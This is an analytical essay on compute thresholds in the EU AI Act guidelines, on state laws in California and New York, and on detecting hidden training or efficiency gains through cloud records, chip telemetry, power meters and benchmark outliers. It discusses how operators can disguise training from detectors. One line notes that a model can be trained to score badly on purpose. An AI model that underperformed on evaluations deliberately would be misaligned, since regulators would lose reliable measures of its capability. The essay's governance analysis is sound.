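The Commission does not require providers to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible text, because that text may be indistinguishable from other public text. Publishing the data would therefore cut this model's compute count by a factor of 54 without changing the model.

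Erben and colleagues recommended leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data that could train other models, even when the data is private. They argued that such data resembles any other dataset, and that the compute behind each sample depends on how many other samples the developer rejected. But they recommended counting the compute used to generate data that is useful only to the model being trained. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and about 10¹¹ to train on it, so counting only the training passes would miss more than 99% of the compute.

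When a developer merges models or starts from existing weights, the Commission also counts the compute used to train those weights. A mixture of experts built from ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, would therefore count as at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, or 10²⁵ FLOP, because combining models tends to add much less capability than the summed compute suggests. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this by attaching many slightly smaller models to a large one. The Commission's rule prevents this but will overstate what most merged models can do.

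The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. This slightly overstates the capability of models trained at low precision, because an operation on 4-bit numbers contributes less to capability than one on 16-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest a worse alternative for networks with 1-bit parameters. They replace 6PD with as little as 0.16PD, because the simpler arithmetic uses about 38 times less energy. But that measures energy rather than operations, and a 38-fold reduction is far too large, since Frantar and colleagues found that models with 1-bit parameters perform like ordinary models with a little under half as many parameters.

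### What the Commission leaves out

When a model is distilled from a parent model, the Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent. It also excludes compute used to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during later training, and compute used to evaluate a finished model. These exclusions make the count easier to calculate, since the distilled model's developer may not know how much compute was used to train the parent.

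The Commission excludes research compute if it improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Its examples are exploratory projects that lead to more efficient training techniques, and failed experiments whose results the developer discards. If an engineer tries 50 designs by hand and adopts the best one, the trials therefore add nothing to the final model's compute count.

The wording is harder to apply to a fully automated architecture search. If a program passed the winning design from a system such as ASI-ARCH straight to the final training run, no human would need to learn anything. Read literally, the exclusion would not apply, and the search would count under the general rule. The rule on discarded synthetic samples supports this reading, because a search must also test many candidates to find the one it keeps.

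The purpose of the exclusion suggests the opposite, because a search for better architectures is an exploratory project that leads to more efficient training whether or not a person reads the results. A developer could also satisfy the wording quite easily by having an engineer study the winning design before approving it. The literal reading is stronger for a search with no human involvement, but this is an interpretation, since the text doesn't mention automated search.

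At present, counting search compute would rarely change a model's classification. The highest estimate for ASI-ARCH's search, 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, is less than 0.4% of 10²⁵ and far inside the 30% margin of error. Counting it would matter if a developer also automated the last stage and trained five finalists at full scale. The guidelines also don't explain how to divide a search's compute among several models that use the same design.

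### One parent, two children

Take a parent with 400 billion parameters, trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer prunes it and trains the smaller model further, using another 3 × 10²⁴. The child inherits its weights, so the Commission's count is

4 × 10²⁵ + 3 × 10²⁴ = 4.3 × 10²⁵

which is well above the 10²⁵ threshold.

Suppose that the developer instead starts a student with random weights and trains it to imitate the same parent. The student has 25 billion parameters and sees 20 trillion tokens, so its training also takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission's text excludes the compute used to train the parent, but it is less clear about the parent's forward passes, which produce the probabilities that the student imitates. The general rule and the rule on private synthetic data both suggest that these passes should count. Erben and colleagues also recommend counting them, although they list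 distillation among the problems that need more work.

| What the count includes | Student's total (FLOP) | Compared with 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 3 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| The same, plus running the parent | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| The same, plus training the parent | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | Above |

The result depends on the relative sizes of the two models. Per active parameter, running the parent takes a third as many operations as training the student. If the parent has r times as many active parameters as the student, the total is 3 × 10²⁴ × (1 + r/3), which reaches the 10²⁵ threshold when r is 7. With a parent of 100 billion active parameters, the total for this student would be 7 × 10²⁴, below the threshold even with the parent's forward passes included.

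The rules treat copying weights very differently from copying behavior. If a child model inherits a tenth of its parent's weights, all of the parent's compute seems to count toward the child's total, because the guidelines don't reduce the count for partial copying. None of the teacher's training compute counts for a student model that copies only behavior, even if the student ends up just as capable. Copying weights usually saves a developer a great deal of training, as it did for Nemotron-51B, but a developer close to the threshold has some reason to start from new weights instead.

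Another passage in the guidelines could close this gap when the same company makes both models. The Commission treats everything the provider develops downstream of a large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it names distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where a model ends. A student distilled in-house might therefore be another version of its parent and share its classification. A legal commentary, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), goes further and counts the original model's compute for distilled variants, which is hard to reconcile with the explicit exclusion of the parent's training. A student that starts from random weights and has its own large pretraining run looks more like a new model, but the guidelines don't settle the question.

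### When another company changes the model

Different rules apply to a company that modifies somebody else's model. The Commission considers it the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. Its indicator of significance is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, a threshold of 1.3 × 10²⁵ for the parent above. An outside company that pruned the parent and added 3 × 10²⁴ would have used 7.5% of the original compute, so it would probably have none of a provider's duties.

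If the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models. A company that added 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the same parent would become a provider if it couldn't find or estimate the parent's compute, but not if that figure was public.

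The Commission justifies the one-third rule by the amount of new data a modification uses, and concedes that few modifications currently reach it. This reasoning fits compression poorly. Nvidia used far less than 1% of the parent's compute to make Nemotron-51B, which has a different architecture from its parent. Capability can also change with very little compute. In one case examined by Erben and colleagues, training a 405-billion-parameter model on human preferences raised its average score from 58.2 to 61.2 using roughly 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute.

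There may also be a gap just below the upper threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total, 1.1 × 10²⁵, would trigger the presumption if one company had done all the training. But the addition is only 22% of the original, so the second company doesn't become a provider, and the first never passed 10²⁵. Read literally, the guidelines require neither company to notify the Commission.

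### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier model. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

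New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. Its definition of distillation included training on a larger model's outputs, so it would have covered training on text the larger model generated as well as training to match its probabilities. Lawmakers later agreed to bring the act closer to California's law, so the June 2025 wording illustrates how such a clause can work but may not match what New York now requires.

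If every number in the example were ten times larger, the parent would take 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the pruned child would count as 4.3 × 10²⁶ in California, and the new student's own training would take 3 × 10²⁵. California's definition would probably not cover the student. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million per 10²⁵ operations, though, its training would cost about $21 million, enough for New York's 2025 clause to cover it.

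At the original scale, neither state's rules would cover any of the three models. New York's clause applied only if the parent passed 10²⁶ operations, so it would not have covered students whose parents fell slightly below that threshold. The student also had to be about as capable as its parent, which a regulator could establish only by testing it. Still, the clause was right to consider whether a more capable model had helped to train the student.

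### The case against fixed thresholds

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Erben and colleagues answer five of her objections: that compute predicts capability less and less well, that the chosen thresholds lack a scientific basis, that the rules don't specify how to count newer techniques, that training compute misses the effects of data and optimization, and that a fixed threshold soon goes out of date.

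The Commission's annex has since largely answered the objection about counting. The objection about prediction is stronger, and the evidence on architecture supports part of it. Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency varies widely, so a model just below a threshold can easily be better than one just above it. But Hooker's examples of small models beating larger ones don't show that compute is useless for predicting the capability of models trained with the most compute, where growth in compute has outweighed differences in efficiency.

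Erben and colleagues reply that the EU can designate a capable model that falls below the threshold. This is a fair defense of the Act, but it does little to defend the threshold, because the Commission would have to find such models by other means. Erben and colleagues also answer the objection about data by promising that adjustments to the threshold will reflect improvements in efficiency. That would normally mean lowering the threshold, but their main recommendation is to raise it.

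Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as a first filter. A later capability test can then release models that the threshold catches unnecessarily, but capable models below the threshold go untested. If compute is used this way, a threshold that is somewhat too low is better than one that is too high, as long as the regulator has enough staff to do the tests.

Thresholds also change what developers build. Erben and colleagues warn that a compute limit rewards techniques that gain capability without using much compute, and may discourage promising techniques that use a lot. A developer just above the threshold has an extra reason to try architecture search or distillation. Over time, models just below the threshold may become unusually capable for the compute they use.

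Alternatives to compute thresholds also have problems. Developers can measure benchmark scores only after training, and they can train a model to score badly on purpose. A threshold based on training cost would be more intuitive, but accountants would have to agree on whether to include salaries and failed experiments. Erben and colleagues note that computation gets about 1.35 times cheaper each year, so a cost threshold would need regular adjustment to represent the same amount of compute.

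None of these training counts includes the compute a model uses to answer questions. A model can do better by reasoning at length, or by producing several answers and choosing the best. Erben and colleagues leave this compute out because they expect customers to decide how much to use, but they would count it when developers use the same techniques during training. Their argument fits a customer who pays for 100 attempts at a problem better than a developer who trains and sells a model specifically to reason at length. Qwen3-30B-A3B shows how much a training threshold can miss. It beat a model with ten times its training compute, but only when it reasoned before answering. Counting this compute would be difficult, though, because it varies with every question and the total grows for as long as people use the model.

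### The case for raising the threshold

Erben and colleagues advise the EU to raise the upper threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, though their advice does not represent the Commission's position. They want the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that regulators can study new capabilities when they first appear. They expected 10²⁵ to catch too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would have passed 10²⁵ by various dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. That range is too wide for planning, but the numbers at the high end would be unmanageable.

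Staffing limits how many models a regulator can evaluate. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers were about to begin in August 2026. That is roughly two people per model if there are 20 models, or one person for every six models if there are 200. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wants regulators to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). That doesn't necessarily require a higher threshold, because an agency can keep broad legal duties and still choose whom to investigate first.

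A single increase in the threshold would soon be outdated. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the compute used to train the largest models grows tenfold in 17 to 20 months, which would leave the new threshold as far below them as the old one was before the change. Erben and colleagues therefore propose reviewing the threshold twice a year. They also consider tying it to the largest known training run, perhaps at a tenth of that run's compute.

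If the threshold rose automatically with the largest training run, a company could game it by announcing an enormous run, which would raise the threshold for everyone, including for its own smaller models. Developers also need to know, before starting a run that may last months, which rules will apply when it ends. A threshold tied only to the largest run would also ignore gains in efficiency, so it could exempt a model that matched the leading models with a twentieth of their compute.

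### Why a fixed danger needs a falling threshold

The argument for lowering the threshold starts from a particular danger, such as a model that could give substantial help to someone attacking a power grid. If better methods reduce the compute needed for that capability by a factor of r each year, a threshold T₀ that is right today has to become

T(t) = T₀ / r^t

after t years. Barnett's argument for lower thresholds has this form. The table compares it with a threshold that stays at a fixed fraction of the largest training runs. Both start at 10²⁵, compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and efficiency improves threefold a year, as in Ho and colleagues' estimate from published results.

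| Years from now | Threshold that follows the largest models | Threshold that follows a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 9.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ |

The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 2,500 after three years. People who want to raise the threshold and people who want to lower it can therefore agree on every fact but disagree about the threshold's purpose. Those who would raise it want to learn about new capabilities early, while those who would lower it want to control a known capability wherever it appears.

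A falling threshold soon becomes impractical. After three years it is close to 10²³ FLOP, a level that at least 201 models had reached by mid-2025, according to Epoch AI. Scher's central estimate is that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 20-fold a year. At that rate, the threshold would drop to about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP after three years, far below all of the Commission's small example models. Most models above it would be harmless, because the estimate describes the most efficient developers and many others would lag behind.

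A lower threshold would also cover old models that took a lot of compute because their methods were poor. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a threshold might need to depend on when a model was developed. A law could, for example, apply 10²⁵ to models trained in one year and 3.3 × 10²⁴ to those trained in the next. This would exempt the old models, but not the many new ones that use inefficient methods or serve a narrow purpose.

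A capability that was once alarming may also become tolerable as people patch software and improve their defenses, and the threshold could then fall more slowly. Erben and colleagues prefer to manage the spread of known capabilities by other means and to lower the threshold only as a last resort. Capability tests are better suited to managing that spread because they measure the danger directly, although somebody still has to decide which small models to test.

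The AI Act contains both aims. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission says this level is not fixed, which supports a rising threshold. But the Act also defines systemic risk partly by harm to public health and safety, and such harm doesn't become acceptable because newer models are more dangerous. The Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold as algorithms improve, which would normally mean lowering it, and as hardware becomes more efficient, which makes large runs cheaper and could justify raising it.

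The choice of aim also determines how much harm a hidden gain can do. Suppose a new architecture improves performance as much as tripling compute would. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, models trained with between 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like models above the threshold without being subject to it. If the threshold rises to 10²⁶ FLOP, the gap runs from 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. The gap is equally wide on a logarithmic scale, but the models in it are more capable and would have been well above the old threshold. A regulator that raises the threshold therefore depends more on its power to designate models and on identifying those that perform unusually well for their declared compute.

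## Whether compute accounting can reveal a hidden gain

A model can perform better than its declared compute suggests either because the developer used more compute than it declared or because it used the declared compute more efficiently than outsiders know.

Suppose two companies each declare a training run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and both models score like typical models trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One company actually used 4 × 10²⁵ and didn't report it, which breaks the EU's notification rule. The other used what it declared, with a method five times as efficient as usual, and broke no rule. A hardware check could expose the first company's underreporting, but it would only confirm that the second company's declaration was accurate.

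### Records from cloud providers

Many AI developers rent their processors from cloud providers, which already record how much each customer uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these providers keep records for regulators and verify what their customers report. From billing and basic technical data, a provider can probably tell what type of work a customer is doing and how much compute it uses. For example, a customer that runs tens of thousands of processors for weeks on a fast shared network is probably training a large model.

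If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days, the chips could perform 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations at their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second each. At the usual utilization of 20% to 60%, they would perform between 1.0 × 10²⁵ and 3.1 × 10²⁵. If the customer declared only a run of 8 × 10²⁴ operations, the chips would have averaged just 16% of their peak speed. That would be a good reason to ask what else the chips were doing, though it wouldn't prove underreporting.

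*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 monitoring and enforcement mechanisms by readiness and classes cloud records as usable now. The main weakness of these records is coverage, since each provider sees only its own customers, and some developers own their data centers or work closely with the company that owns them. Erben and colleagues add that about 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments or the providers themselves to cooperate.

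Regulators can also compare a developer's compute estimate based on chip-hours with one based on the architecture, and Erben and colleagues suggest adding a third based on energy use. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of 2, but Erben and colleagues write that a gap of more than a factor of 10 would be evidence of non-compliance. That limit is generous, since the company that used 4 × 10²⁵ and declared 8 × 10²⁴ understated its compute by only a factor of 5. The developer also supplies most of the figures, so the comparison is better at finding mistakes than fraud.

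A mismatch between compute estimates can have an innocent cause. If a model runs its layers several times per token, the estimate from chip-hours will be higher than the one from 6PD. A regulator who followed up the discrepancy would learn that the design was unusual, but not whether it made the model more capable. A mixture of experts, which does improve capability, produces no mismatch if the developer correctly uses active parameters.

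### Recognizing training from chips and power meters

Records are less useful if a developer doesn't report a run or describes it as something else. Two studies from 2026 tested whether physical measurements could distinguish training from other work.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. The runs included training, answering questions with trained models, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier then learned to recognize training from the readings, without access to code, data or model weights.

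The classifier was 98.2% accurate. It correctly identified 98.9% of training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other workloads. At those error rates, if only one in a hundred workloads were training, about three out of four flagged workloads would be false positives, so a regulator would need repeated readings or other evidence before acting.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to disguise training. The classifier's accuracy averaged 95.2% against most kinds of disguise it had not seen before, but fell to between 43% and 87% when the operator knew how an earlier version of it worked. The measurements came from real chips, but on machines with at most eight of them. The results also assume that the operator can't alter the readings. Ensuring this would require secure hardware and a protected connection to the regulator.

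A power meter outside the operator's control avoids that assumption. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detect large training runs by the rhythm of their power use. About once a second, the chips draw a lot of power while they calculate, then less while they exchange results. The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or networks become congested, so a test for one fixed frequency soon fails. Their detector instead looks for a slowly changing frequency, using a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research.

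When the operator did not try to hide training, the detector found at least 96% of training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% rate would mean about three false alarms a day at each site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tested a stricter rule that combines a whole day of readings and allows a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. With that rule, the detector found at least 87% of runs that used the most effective of eight concealment strategies. In small training experiments, that strategy needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same loss.

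All the power recordings were simulated. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training power from earlier research, but they built their own model of power use during ordinary question-answering and chose how strongly that power would vary. The detector also responds to any strong, regular cycle in the right range, even one that doesn't come from training. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study had measured the false-positive rate of power-based detection. There is now an estimate, but nobody has tested the detector at a real data center.

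Kimpson and colleagues also cite Gargiulo and Kulp, who clamped a current probe around a chip's power cables and identified training with 97% accuracy. The probe took 10 million readings a second and had to be placed inside the machine, so it would be much harder to use across a large site than one meter at the power supply.

These detectors determine whether chips are training a model, but they don't measure how many operations the training takes. Meters built into the chips could do that, and Ansari reports that the H100 already has counters for operations. But those counters aren't secure against tampering, and he cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become common enough to be useful.

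Even a perfectly accurate measure of compute would not show a gain in efficiency, because it counts a multiplication the same way whether the architecture is good or bad. Neither chip-hours nor power use would have revealed that Merrill and colleagues' hybrid learned more from each token than Olmo 3. Heim and colleagues find that providers can't check finer details, such as what data a customer trained on, without access to the customer's code and data.

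### What an unusually high score can show

A regulator can look for hidden efficiency only by testing what the model can do. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, mainly to find underreporting. If scores rise predictably with compute, a regulator can use a model's score to estimate the compute normally needed to reach it. An efficient model would also score higher than its reported compute predicts.

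The relationship can be written as

S = a + b log₁₀(E × C)

Here C is the compute the developer actually used and E is its efficiency relative to the reference models, so a typical reference model has E = 1. S is the score in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers. The constants a and b come from fitting a line to the reference models. Mertens and colleagues use an equation of this form to convert differences in score into multiples of compute.

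Solving for the unknowns gives

E × C = 10^((S − a)/b)

The regulator knows everything on the right, so the score determines the product of efficiency and compute, but not either one alone. In the example, the product is 4 × 10²⁵, which fits both the underreporting company (C = 4 × 10²⁵, E = 1) and the efficient company (C = 8 × 10²⁴, E = 5). More benchmarks of the same kind would measure the product more precisely but still wouldn't separate efficiency from compute.

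Compute accounting helps here because it limits C. Suppose hardware records show that the developer can't have used more than 1.3 times what it declared, which happens to match the Commission's margin of error. Then C is at most 1.04 × 10²⁵, and E must be at least

4 × 10²⁵ / 1.04 × 10²⁵ ≈ 3.8

Undeclared compute can explain a factor of 1.3 at most, so the remaining factor of 3.8 must come from efficiency or something else. This test for hidden efficiency depends on how accurately compute is recorded. If the records were accurate only to within a factor of 2, the remainder would be 2.5. If they were accurate only to within a factor of 10, undeclared compute could explain the whole result.

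The factor of 5 is uncertain because it depends on the slope b. Across all their models, Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro by 0.79. With that slope, a fivefold gain takes a model from 50% to 63%. For major developers alone, the slope was 1.10 for the half of the models with less compute and 0.47 for the half with more. The same 13-point lead would represent a factor of about 3 with the first slope and 15 with the second. Regulators care most about high-compute models, where a small difference in score translates into the largest and least certain difference in efficiency.

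### Other explanations for a high score

E in this equation covers everything that improves a score except the compute in C. A better architecture is one possible cause of an improvement, but often not the most likely one.

A small model may have inherited its capability from a larger one. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% on MMLU-Pro after correcting for guesses. In early 2023 it was Google's Flan-UL2, trained with about 1.3 × 10²³ operations. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later took the record with about 2.5 × 10²¹, roughly a fiftieth as much. That figure excludes the training of its parent, a 15-billion-parameter model that Nvidia pruned and distilled to make Minitron. Nvidia had trained the parent on 8 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.2 × 10²³ operations by the 6PD formula. With the parent's training included, Minitron took nearly six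 times as much compute as Flan-UL2.

Better training data can have the same effect as a better design, as Patel and Han's experiments showed. The developer may also have focused on the subject being tested. A regulator might still want to know about either, since the model is just as capable whatever the reason, but neither would be evidence of an architectural breakthrough that other models could use.

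One explanation for a high score is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test questions, or close copies of them, during training. A little contamination can look like a large gain. With a slope of 0.79, five extra points look like 1.8 times as much compute when added to a score of 50%, and nine times as much when added to 90%. Regulators can reduce this problem by using new or secret questions. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for contamination in frontier models' scores on a 2025 mathematics competition and found no clear evidence that it had raised them, so this explanation needs checking before anyone accepts it.

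Extra compute used while answering can also raise a model's score. Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis because their data didn't include that compute. A regulator who compared a reasoning model with their line would probably overestimate its training efficiency. The comparison is fair only if the models have similar limits on how long they can reason.

These effects can also hide a real gain. If a developer combines a design that is four times as efficient with data that is only a quarter as good, the model will score exactly as its compute suggests. A model with an unremarkable score may still have a better architecture, which would show only when someone trained it on better data.

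### How much models normally vary

Differences as large as a factor of 5 are common. The 41-fold difference that Mertens and colleagues found within companies on MMLU-Pro is between the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the ratio was 186.

These ratios give a rough idea of how often an ordinary model would look unusually efficient. If the logarithm of efficiency follows a bell curve, then the share of models that beat the middle of the range by a given factor is:

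| Apparent gain in efficiency | Share of ordinary models, MMLU-Pro | Share of ordinary models, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 32% | 37% |
| 3 times | 22% | 30% |
| 5 times | 13% | 21% |
| 10 times | 6% | 13% |
| 20 times | 2% | 7% |

If a regulator investigated every model that appeared at least five times as efficient as normal on MMLU-Pro, it would flag about 13.5% of ordinary models. To reduce this to 2%, it would have to raise the threshold to about 20 times. In the ablations described earlier, design changes since 2017 increased efficiency only a few-fold, so a new architecture with a gain of that size would usually not stand out from normal variation.

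The problem may be worse than the table shows, because the table leaves out differences between developers. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. A regulator who used the same line for every developer would flag many Microsoft models. Adjusting for each developer solves this, but it also hides any lasting advantage that a developer has kept secret.

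Some of the variation comes from poor data about compute. Mertens and colleagues had to use a third party's estimates for several large proprietary models. If an estimate of compute is a third of the true figure, the model will appear three times as efficient as it is. Their sample also includes many versions of the same base models, fine-tuned by different people with different aims. A regulator with verified compute figures and a consistent set of tests could probably narrow the range, although nobody has shown by how much.

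A hidden gain may be easier to detect by comparing a model with others in its family, meaning a series of models that a developer trained in much the same way at different sizes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studied 77 models from 21 families and reduced their benchmark results to a few underlying measures of capability, the first of which accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Within each family, this measure rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, which explained over 90% of the differences. Most of the unexplained variation was between families.

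This doesn't contradict the 41-fold differences within companies, because one company may release several families and many specialized versions. It suggests that a developer's own earlier models provide a better reference line. If a developer's last four models lie close to a line and the next one is well above it, something has changed, even if other companies' models are widely scattered. The change may be in the data rather than the design, since developers often improve both together.

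Ruan and colleagues also put models from different families on one scale by calculating how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match each one, much as E × C does. But they allow both the slope and the height of the line to differ between families, so a value of E measured on a developer's small models may be wrong for its largest.

Another approach is to compare a model with the best models rather than with the average. Zhang and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to the results of several thousand models so that, at any level of compute, about 98% of models score below the curve. At 10²⁴ operations, the curves were at 56% for MMLU-Pro and 54% for hard mathematics. A higher score at that compute would be unusual even among efficient models.

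Zhang and colleagues then checked each curve against models from the next few months. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. These four curves were quite stable, but up to 4% of new models could still be above them, twice the intended share. In mathematics the curve kept rising, so a regulator using an old curve would flag models simply for being recent. The curves also rely largely on open-weight models, and far fewer examples would be available near the frontier.

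A curve of this kind could reveal that the whole field had become more efficient, which a test of individual models can't. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new family of architectures could raise the best attainable score at a given compute. More new models than expected would then be above the old curve. A regulator could notice this even if no single model was far enough ahead to justify an investigation, but only after several developers had adopted the change and released their models. It would still have to find out whether the cause was architecture, data or later training.

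### What would add information

Testing capabilities earlier would do the most to reduce the danger. A developer can use a model internally before releasing it, and an outlier test on public models comes too late to detect that use. If independent evaluators tested every large model before internal use, a hidden gain would matter less, although the evaluators wouldn't learn why the model was so capable.

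Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify the regulator three to four weeks before training, again when training ends, and once more when the model is final. The end of training would suit a first round of tests. They also mention Chan's (2024) idea that regulators could ask developers to predict a model's test results from early evaluations. A model that did much better than its developer predicted would be worth examining, even if it was unremarkable compared with other companies' models.

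Developers can also use effective compute to decide when to test. Suppose a company last tested a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its new model used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only 1.5 times as much, but the new training method is three times as efficient, so effective compute has risen by a factor of 4.5. A rule that required tests after a fourfold rise would apply if it were based on effective compute but not if it were based on ordinary compute.

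Several companies wrote rules like this into their first safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework (December 2023) called for evaluations whenever effective compute doubled, and Anthropic's (September 2023) called for them whenever it rose fourfold. Google DeepMind's (May 2024) aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase. The companies have since revised these documents, so the multiples show how a trigger works but may not reflect current practice.

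A developer is better placed than a regulator to estimate E because it can train small models with the old and new methods on the same data. But Heim and Koessler's objections to regulating effective compute still apply, so an effective-compute trigger is useful for deciding when to run further tests but much less useful as a legal limit.

Regulators could ask for the evidence behind these estimates. Erben and colleagues already suggest that a notification include details of the architecture and training recipe, and the results of ablation experiments. A claim that a method is "three times as efficient" would be of little use unless the regulator also knew the reference method, the measure of performance, the range of compute the developer tested, and any parent model or teacher. Companies will regard much of this as a trade secret, but they could disclose it confidentially, or disclose the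 size of a gain without publishing how they achieved it.

A regulator could then run some ablations itself. Erben and colleagues raise this possibility but warn that experiments to measure algorithmic efficiency are prohibitively expensive. That is true near the frontier, but small experiments cost little. Suppose a regulator trains the reference design and the new one, each on the reference data and on the new data. Training all four combinations at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations would take 4.4 × 10²² operations in total. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of $7 million per 10²⁵ operations, that would cost about $31,000, plus the salaries of qualified staff. Four runs at 10²⁴ operations each would cost $2.8 million.

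The regulator could use the results to divide the unexplained factor of 3.8 into parts. If the new design alone gave a gain of 1.5, the new data alone a gain of 2, and both together a gain of 3, a factor of about 1.3 would remain to be explained by inheritance, contamination or later training. The regulator would then know that the new design was better but was not the main reason for the high score.

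The weakness of this method is that it extrapolates from small runs to a much larger one. The real run, at 8 × 10²⁴ operations, is 800 times as large as a run of 10²², and forecasts from small runs can be as uncertain as Merrill and colleagues' were. Ablations are most reliable for gains that stay the same at every scale and least reliable for gains that grow with compute, which would do most to undermine a compute threshold.
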